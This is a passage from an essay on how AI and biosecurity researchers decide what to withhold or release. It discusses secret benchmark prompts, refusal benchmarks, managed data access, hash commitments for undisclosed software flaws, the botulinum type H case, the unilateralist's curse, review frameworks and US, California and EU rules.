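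Preventing misuse and keeping the test unseen are both reasons to withhold the prompts from the public. If misuse were the only worry, MLCommons would have good reason to give developers every prompt that defeated their systems, so that they could fix the weaknesses. But to keep the test unseen, it has to withhold the prompts from developers in particular. Maple and colleagues recommend telling developers in general terms how a safeguard failed, while protecting the test items.

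The reasons for withholding a prompt also stop applying at different times. Once MLCommons retires a prompt from the test, it no longer needs to stop developers from training on that prompt, but the prompt may still work as an attack. The grader's thresholds, by contrast, could help a developer tune a system's answers to pass, but would probably be of little use to a criminal.

Either kind of secrecy makes the results harder to check. MLCommons keeps the full record of prompts, answers and human ratings, and lets authorised auditors and researchers see it under controlled conditions. So far, a member of the consortium has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks. That is better than no review, but less independent than a review by an outsider.

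### Two benchmarks about dangerous biology

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports how each AI system performs on one type of harm, which is the kind of result that MLCommons held back. Its benchmark contains 542 prompts that 15 experts wrote to test whether AI models refuse dangerous questions about biology and answer harmless ones. The benchmark sorts its subject matter into three tiers.

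- *Catastrophe Avoidance* covers a very narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. The researchers want developers to remove this material from training data and models to refuse questions about it.
- *Biomedical DURC* (dual-use research of concern) covers research with notable potential for misuse. The researchers would let verified scientists ask about it, with oversight from their institutions.
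- *Related Biology* covers harmless biology, including general or widely known facts about risky subjects. Models should answer these questions for everyone.

The proposed tiers cover what AI models should answer, not what the researchers release. Marshall and colleagues share their data on request with organisations that have a track record in AI safety research. This probably keeps the data from most criminals, but a capable student with no track record may also have trouble getting it.

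Marshall and colleagues published scores for each of 52 named models and set up a public website to track them. Refusal rates on risky prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. The researchers hope that public comparison will reward developers whose models refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. But they warn that a malicious person can search for a permissive model, and their ranking makes that search easier.

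The ranking probably saves such a person little time. Every downloadable model in the study refused fewer than half of the risky prompts, so someone trying models at random would soon find a permissive one. The scores also don't measure whether the answers were accurate or useful, and they go out of date quickly. When the researchers retested four leading models in July, three of the scores had changed by between 12 and 28 percentage points since May.

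Marshall and colleagues were more careful about a gap the models shared. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one dangerous theme, and that theme accounted for over 40% of the mistakes that the four most cautious models made on risky prompts. The researchers reported this but replaced the theme's name with a code. Readers can learn that the gap exists and how large it is, and developers can ask for the data. I expect withholding the name to limit misuse more than withholding all 52 scores would have.

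In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) released even less of their test. It contains 107 tasks for AI agents, of which 61 are ordinary pieces of research and 46 are fictional requests that conceal a hazard. The researchers published one example of each kind and restricted access to the full set, a restriction they describe as consistent with accepted practice in biosecurity research.

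That explanation fits the 46 hazardous tasks better than the 61 ordinary ones, which the researchers adapted from published studies. A biologist is unlikely to learn much from a single ordinary task that they couldn't learn from the original study. The researchers may still have good reasons to withhold the ordinary tasks, such as stopping developers from training on the test. But if researchers give one reason for everything they withhold, outsiders can't judge which parts would be safe to release.

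### Managed access to a study of DNA screening

*Managed access* means giving withheld material to vetted people under stated conditions. A prominent example comes from research on the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this software would recognise hazardous proteins after AI tools had redesigned them. Thousands of the redesigned versions passed the screening.

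The researchers, including scientists at Microsoft, worked with others in the field to update the screening software, and published the study in *Science* in October 2025. They put the sensitive data and code under managed access. A separate organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, reviews who requests them and why.

Researchers commonly promise to share material "on request", but they may be slow to help a rival or a critic, and they may change jobs or stop answering email. A separate organisation that handles requests has less reason to favour anyone, although it needs money and expertise to keep making good decisions for years.

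Managed access can't remove all the risk. Marshall and colleagues point out that people can share their login details, and that it is easier to verify who someone is than what they intend to do. Managed access can also be slow. In the United States, committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to consider a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary.

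### Restricting data before it spreads

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) make that complaint in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, but they still want managed access for some biological data. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | What an AI model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
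| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users must also prove their identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Users must also get approval for what they plan to do |
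| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its known natural forms | Screening before access |

For the top two levels, Bloomfield and colleagues propose *trusted research environments*, in which scientists send their code to a secure computer that holds the data. They receive results that someone has checked, but never download the data. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way.

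Under these levels, old material can count as more hazardous when it is put in a new format. A virus's genetic sequence alone may belong in BDL-1, but a dataset that matches such sequences with laboratory measurements of what they do can belong in BDL-3 or BDL-4.

Bloomfield and colleagues would apply their rules only to newly created data. Their evidence helps explain why. When the developers of two biological AI models left certain virus data out of training, the models became worse at tasks involving viruses. But some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained one of the models further on the kind of data its developers had left out, and its predictions improved. Anyone with enough skill can do the same if the missing data is public.

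New data is easier to control because few people have it. Producing it is also expensive and requires expertise, so the argument that others would find it anyway is weaker than it is for a jailbreak that someone can write in an afternoon.

The main uncertainty is whether models need the new data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that detailed measurements are especially important for dangerous abilities, but they acknowledge that several models use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and spread. If models can learn enough from sequences already public, restricting new measurements will burden scientists and achieve little. The researchers say their levels would then need revision. They would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because fast sharing can save lives.

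### How to prove possession of a secret finding

A team that withholds a finding has trouble proving that it has one. In 2026 Anthropic addressed this problem for software flaws by publishing a *hash* of each finding. A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and it works as follows:

1. Anthropic writes the details of a flaw in a file.
2. It runs the file through a public formula called SHA-3-512, which turns a file of any length into a string of 512 bits (ones and zeros).
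3. It publishes the string and keeps the file secret.
4. When it is safe to do so, it publishes the file. Anyone can run the file through the same formula and check that the result matches the string.

The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to write a different file with the same hash. So if a file's hash matches the one Anthropic published, Anthropic must have had that exact file when it published the hash.

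A hash protects a secret only if the file is hard to guess. If the file contained only the name of a program, an outsider could calculate the hashes of a thousand program names and look for a match. Anthropic says each file includes the flaw's location, technical details and instructions for reproducing it, so a guess would have to match all of this character for character.

Anthropic's list of software flaws had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainers, it publishes only a hash and a date. After reporting the flaw, it adds severity ratings and the date of discovery. It names the software and the type of flaw only when the private disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list, so the company can't quietly remove its mistakes.

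The dates are less trustworthy than the hashes, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash. If someone saved a copy of the list, an outsider can be sure only that Anthropic had the file by the day it published the hash.

A hash also can't prove that a finding is correct, since a file of false claims can be hashed too. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, Anthropic said when it announced Mythos Preview in April that the model had found thousands of flaws and that 99% of them had no patch yet. The lack of patches was a good reason to withhold the details, but without them outsiders couldn't check the claim. Tom's Hardware objected in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied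 on just 198 manual reviews.

The outside reviews that followed are a better answer to this objection than the hashes. By November, security firms Anthropic had hired had examined 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real flaws. But of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, it knew of patches for only 629. Publishing all the details then would have helped attackers exploit many flaws that still had no fix.

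AI researchers could use hashes for other withheld material. A team that fears losing credit to a rival could publish a hash of its result and release the result later. A benchmark's creators could publish a hash of their secret test set, so that an auditor who later sees the set can check that nobody has changed it.

### The botulinum toxin that existing medicine could treat

The botulinum case mentioned earlier shows what can go wrong when researchers withhold material without a good way to share it. Scientists at California's public health department found an unusual toxin in bacteria from a baby with botulism. The antitoxins they tried did not work against it, and in 2013 the scientists reported it as a new type, H. They left its genetic sequence out of their papers so that nobody could make a poison that doctors couldn't treat.

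*Secret Botulism Paper Published*, in The Scientist, reports that US government agencies approved publication of a paper on a new botulinum toxin on the condition that it omit the DNA sequence, and that no such paper had done so before. *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that two commentators knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had voluntarily withheld findings for security reasons. Scientific American reported that the journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

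But an antitoxin already existed. In 2015 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin reported that a licensed antitoxin blocked the toxin completely in mice and cell cultures. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types, A and F, and antitoxin against type A worked on it. Susan Maslanka of the CDC told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older antitoxin, which may have been less potent, although she called this a guess.

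Withholding the toxin's sequence until there was an effective antitoxin made it harder to discover that an existing one already worked. Robert Tauxe of the CDC told NPR that the part of the toxin the immune system recognises is very similar to that of type A (*Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded*, 2014). If other experts had seen the sequence, they might have noticed the resemblance and tested the right antitoxin sooner.

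Besides lacking the sequence, other laboratories had trouble getting the bacteria, which they needed to test antitoxins against the toxin. The CDC first asked for the strain in 2011, two years before the papers appeared, and received it in January 2014, according to NPR (2014). Other botulinum experts also tried to get it. The delay in sharing the bacteria may therefore have mattered more than the omission of the sequence from the papers.

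It would be unfair to judge the California team only by what scientists learned later, because if its tests had been right, publishing the sequence could have helped someone make an untreatable poison. The department told CIDRAP that it did not usually identify such agents and that it had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat.

Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the US biosecurity advisory board, thought that leaving the sequence out of the papers was an effective solution, but he objected that the team did not share it privately either. He argued that the team could have given the sequence to qualified laboratories under confidentiality agreements, which would have greatly helped them understand the toxin. Instead, other scientists eventually had to work out the sequence again themselves.

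Keim also worried that researchers could use security as an excuse to hold back competitors. He suggested giving sensitive data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date by which its owners must release it. A release deadline would prevent a team from keeping material secret out of habit, but some data could be just as dangerous in ten years. For such data, setting a date to review the decision to withhold it seems safer.

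Withholding something can also draw attention to it. The missing sequence made headlines that an ordinary paper on botulism would not have. Lewis and colleagues warn that trying to make information secret late can backfire. Attackers learn which approaches experts fear from a public argument about whether researchers should have released something, and the attention can reward researchers who want notoriety or citations.

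An AI team that deletes its code after a complaint faces the same problem, since anyone who notices the deletion learns which old copies are worth finding. Withholding material before the first upload is much easier. MLCommons sent its preliminary results and disclosure plan to working group members and outside experts before it published the benchmark, while it could still change its decision on any item.

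## Who decides, and by what rules?

Many AI research teams decide what to release without the kind of outside advice that MLCommons sought. A team that withholds a result may achieve little if another team has the same result and releases it.

Suppose ten teams independently find the same harmful result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The result stays private only if all ten judge correctly:

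chance that at least one team publishes = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when each member of a group can, without the others' agreement, take a step that affects everyone. The most optimistic member then decides for the whole group. Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

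In the model, each team wants to do what is best for everyone, and its estimate of the value of publishing is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose publication would do one unit of harm, and the teams' errors have a standard deviation of one unit. A single team would wrongly publish about 16% of the time, but with four teams, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%.

The curse also weakens the argument that others would find a result anyway. If a team is right that ten other teams already have its result, it is in the situation where the curse is most dangerous. If none of those teams has published, some may have considered it and decided against it. Their silence is only weak evidence of this, since they may have found the result too dull to write up, but it is a reason to try to consult them before publishing.

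### How to avoid the curse

Teams could share their evidence and reasoning until they agree. But they may not know who the other teams are, and sharing the evidence may spread the information they are worried about.

A team can also be more cautious without talking to anyone, by asking before it publishes whether publication would still look worthwhile if every other team with the result had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires in a simple case, where publication is as likely to be good as bad and the teams' errors are as large as the typical benefit or harm. If only one team has the result, it should publish if its estimate of the value is above zero. If four teams have it, each should publish only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

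The remaining option is to let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person choose, removes the extra risk of having many decision-makers. A majority vote is better, because if ten teams each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that six or more are wrong is about 1 in 6,800.

Research teams are unlikely to make independent errors. If ten teams have all read the same survey that wrongly calls a technique widely known, they may all wrongly conclude that publishing the technique is safe, and a vote among them would not correct the mistake.

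Group decisions can also err the other way, by blocking useful papers. Suppose ten reviewers must all approve a useful paper, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A single cautious body that can stop publication may also block useful papers, and its mistakes are hard to notice because nobody sees the benefits of a paper that never appeared.

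Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the objection that many people in history who defied their peers turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this concession. In answer to the objection, Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that acting alone used to help because scholars were too deferential, whereas scientists today win prizes for being first.

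Ellsberg's case also differs from most research on misuse. The public needed to see the documents, but a bank can act on a warning about AI scam letters without seeing the prompts that produced them. A team that fears its peers will silence it can publish the warning and let a group decide only whether to release the operational detail.

### RAND's framework

Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, describe a procedure for deciding what to disclose. They developed it for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, but they hope other institutions will adapt it. It works as follows:

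1. Before submitting a proposal, the lead researcher fills in a form called Part I, which usually takes less than half an hour. It begins by asking whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new example of a known type, or amplify an existing hazard. If the answer is "yes" or "maybe", the researcher describes the possible harm, who might cause it and how to reduce the risk. The form also covers the benefits of the research.
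2. Within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the project's midpoint, the team fills in Part II. This has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Four of the answers receive a score for likelihood, from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain). Another four receive a score for consequences, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).
3. The team averages each set of four scores and converts the averages into "anchored" scores. It looks these up in a five-by-five matrix, which places the project in one of four risk groups.
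4. The organisation's leaders use the risk group, the written answers and the expected benefits to decide what to do. They can ask an independent review body for advice.
5. When the project ends, the team repeats both forms before publishing, in case the work has produced a hazard that nobody expected.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous information, such as methods or sensitive datasets |
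| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

An invented example shows how the procedure handles a compilation. Some botanists want to publish a map of where a rare orchid grows, using museum labels, walkers' blogs and old field guides. Every sighting is already public, but with the map, orchid thieves wouldn't have to search for each one.

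The botanists should answer "yes" to the opening question, because the map amplifies an existing hazard. Suppose their likelihood scores in Part II are 2, 3, 3 and 4 (average 3), their consequence scores are 1, 2, 2 and 3 (average 2), and the anchored scores are the same as these averages. Atanda and colleagues place a project with these scores in the intermediate group. The botanists would therefore publish their findings about where the orchid is declining but leave out the exact locations, which they could share privately with conservation groups.

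But the botanists might answer "no" to the opening question because every sighting is already public. They would then skip the questions about harm, and the project would go ahead as harmless unless a manager disagreed. Part II covers how novel and accessible the information is, but Atanda and colleagues don't explain how much public availability should lower a score or describe a separate step for combinations of public facts. An organisation that adopts the framework could fix this by adding a question to Part I about what the combined facts reveal, or what work they save, compared with the same facts kept separate.

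Scoring also loses information. Atanda and colleagues note that a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance fall into the same category, although the second is 100 times as high. They recommend particular care with harms that are unlikely but severe. Averaging causes a similar problem, because scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 have the same average as four scores of 3. In the earlier puzzle model, a single hard piece could make a project almost impossible, but an average could hide this.

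The review body is only partly independent, despite its name. The organisation's leaders decide when to convene it, some of its members work for the organisation, and it can only give advice, so the organisation still makes the final decision about publishing. The framework reduces the unilateralist's curse inside an organisation, since individual researchers no longer decide alone, but not between organisations, because each one that adopted it would still decide separately.

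No national body fills this gap in the United States. Atanda and colleagues say that federal review applies only to federally funded research. They also cite an argument that the biosecurity board that judged the bird flu papers has rarely been consulted and no longer helps scientists with difficult cases.

### Review by funders and laboratories

Funders can intervene before a hazardous result exists. *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives them a quick way to identify proposals that need closer attention. The first question is whether the research takes place entirely on computers. If so, the funder must rely on other guidelines, because NTI is still developing its guidance for such work. The main screening process therefore does not cover a biology project that consists only of training or testing an AI model.

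In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A strong majority thought their institutions should check work for potential harms before publication. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is better evidence about the history of the idea than about researchers' current views.

Conjecture, an AI company in London, published its internal policy on information hazards in 2022. The policy classifies each project as secret, private or public, which determines whom staff may talk to about it. This can prevent leaks long before anyone drafts a paper. But the categories don't indicate how much of a project outsiders already know.

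*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a more formal committee, including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. For claims that companies or governments will use to justify deploying an AI system, the paper proposes a permanent body that keeps minutes, similar to the boards that review medical research.

To restrict part of a result, the committee would have to complete and sign a form with five items:

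- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the harm is and how bad it could be
- whether redaction, controlled access or another measure could reduce the risk
- how much the team will disclose
- when, or under what conditions, the committee will reconsider

The committee would also publish a log entry with its members' names, the kinds of material it had withheld and the date of the next review. Anyone who thought the restriction was too broad could challenge it, and a new committee would reconsider it. At least half of the new committee's members must have had no part in the original decision.

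The five items do not include prior availability. A careful committee could consider it under plausibility, since restricting material that everyone can already use would prevent little harm. But without a specific question about it, one committee might treat a forgotten forum post as proof that secrecy is pointless, while another might ignore a popular free tool.

The proposal also has a larger gap. A committee meets only when a team wants to withhold something, so a team that wrongly believes its result is safe can publish everything without committee review. The procedure helps prevent unjustified secrecy but does little about the unilateralist's curse. RAND's procedure is better in this respect because every project has to go through it.

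A common reason for full release is that other researchers need the details to check the work. *Epistemic Norms* also reports a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. The sample was tiny and only one person coded the papers. Still, a team that releases hazardous details so that others can check its work should have some idea of who will do it.

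### Review by conferences and journals

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes two recommendations each to researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Report more about their work, including its possible consequences, and make discussion of those consequences normal |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences earlier, and commend researchers who identify harmful ones |
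| Conferences and journals | Make engagement with consequences a criterion in peer review, and set up a separate review process for risk |

Partnership on AI comes closest to asking whether information was already public when it recommends that authors explain how much their paper contributes. The contribution may range from a slight improvement on an existing benchmark to an entirely new technique. Partnership on AI says authors generally have a greater responsibility to consider the consequences when their contribution is larger.

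Scientific contribution is a reasonable basis for deciding which papers deserve the most attention, but it is a poor measure of added risk. Reviewers might see no scientific novelty in a program that automates a known scam, even though it could help thousands of people who couldn't have written it run the scam.

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest AI conferences, has a code of ethics for authors and reviewers. Authors should consider foreseeable misuse, including fraud and harassment, and explain the known or expected consequences of their work. If a model has a high risk of misuse, they should release it with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. If a paper exposes a security flaw, they should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures.

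The code doesn't call for authors to state how much of a hazardous result is already public, or whether their work combines public material in a new way. Its request that authors provide enough information for others to reproduce their results can conflict with the advice on safeguards. The code also prohibits the circulation of research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity." This rule could cause trouble if reviewers take it literally, because almost any detailed study of fraud could help a fraudster a little.

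In a call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) explains that ethics reviewers mainly examine papers that the ordinary reviewers have flagged, and recommend ways to reduce harm. They cannot reject papers. The program committee makes that decision, and rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. In past cases, the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS also avoids labelling flagged papers publicly, which is a sensible precaution because a label could draw attention to harmful information.

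Timing limits what these reviewers can achieve. NeurIPS lets authors post preprints, so a paper may already have been online before the main ethics review, which ran from 6 to 20 July in 2026.

Conferences have recognised in their rules that papers can cause harm together. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* say that real-world impact often comes from "the cumulative progress of many papers," so it is difficult to attribute to any single paper. The ethics guidelines of TMLR, a machine-learning journal, contain the same sentence. This is true, but a reviewer could use it to justify approving every paper unless someone at the conference also considers all the papers on the same type of misuse together.

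Computer security conferences expect authors to justify more of their choices. Since 2025, USENIX Security, a leading one, has required authors to discuss the ethics of their work in the paper. It also expects them to share their code and data by default and to explain anything they withhold. This discourages teams from citing vague safety concerns to withhold material, but it puts the burden of proof on those that do withhold it. As Shevlane and Dafoe argued, sharing by default makes more sense for software flaws that a vendor can patch than for scams that exploit people's trust.

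The table compares how four sets of rules deal with prior availability.

| Rules | Who makes the decision | Whether they ask about prior availability |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's framework | The organisation's leaders | Partly, in questions about novelty and accessibility |
| Partnership on AI's recommendations | Authors, research leaders and reviewers, at different stages | Indirectly, by asking how much the paper contributes |
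| The committee in *Epistemic Norms* | The committee, but only when a team wants to withhold something | Not as a required item |
| The NeurIPS code of ethics | The program committee | No |

A conference could fill this gap by adding a short question to its submission form. Authors who argue that their material is already public could name the closest public source, say who can realistically use it, and describe what their own version adds. Only reviewers should see the answers, since published answers could guide people to the most useful sources.

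### US export controls

Most of the rules above are voluntary or apply only to people who want to publish in a particular place. Export controls are law, and they treat published information differently from unpublished information.

The main US rules for civilian and dual-use technology are the Export Administration Regulations. Under definitions adopted in 2016, they generally do not cover unclassified technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting something on an open website counts as publishing it. So does submitting a manuscript to a journal or an open conference, which avoids the problem Fouchier faced with his bird flu paper in the Netherlands. Exceptions include some encryption software, and other US rules restrict Americans from helping foreign weapons programmes.

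The exemption can make full publication legally simpler than a more cautious release. If a team posts its code publicly, the regulations usually stop applying to it. If the team gives the code only to vetted researchers who promise not to share it, the code is still unpublished, and sending it to a colleague abroad may count as an export. Many exports don't need a licence, but a team that uses managed access has to check whether its own do.

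The exemption also generally covers a compilation once its authors have posted it openly, however much it adds to its sources. The exemption is not evidence that the compilation is safe, because it depends on whether people can get the information, not on what they can do with it.

### Safety reports in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train the AI models requiring the most computing power. They must publish certain safety information, but may redact it where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company that redacts something must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

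The California act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model provides if that information is already publicly available, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). A company therefore can't use this exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer, which limits the problem of moving baselines.

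The condition about form could also matter when a model aggregates public information. Suppose a model combines facts from 20 obscure papers into a workable plan that appears nowhere else. On a natural reading, the exclusion shouldn't apply, because the plan isn't available in a substantially similar form. But the act doesn't mention aggregation, and a company could argue that the exclusion covers each fact separately. Regulators could settle this by saying whether to compare the whole answer or each of its parts with public sources.

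The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove details that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the European Commission's AI Office receives fuller versions that include those details.

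The California act and the European code govern what large developers must report about their own models. Neither gives researchers a general rule for publishing papers. Both allow redactions for commercial reasons as well as safety, so a gap in a report does not necessarily mean that something dangerous was left out.

If a university team ranks 20 chatbots by how well they write scam letters, neither export controls nor the NeurIPS code would normally require it to assess or explain what the ranking reveals beyond each chatbot's abilities. Export controls would probably also allow the team to post the ranking openly. Unless its university, funder or publisher asks what the ranking adds, the team has to raise that question itself.
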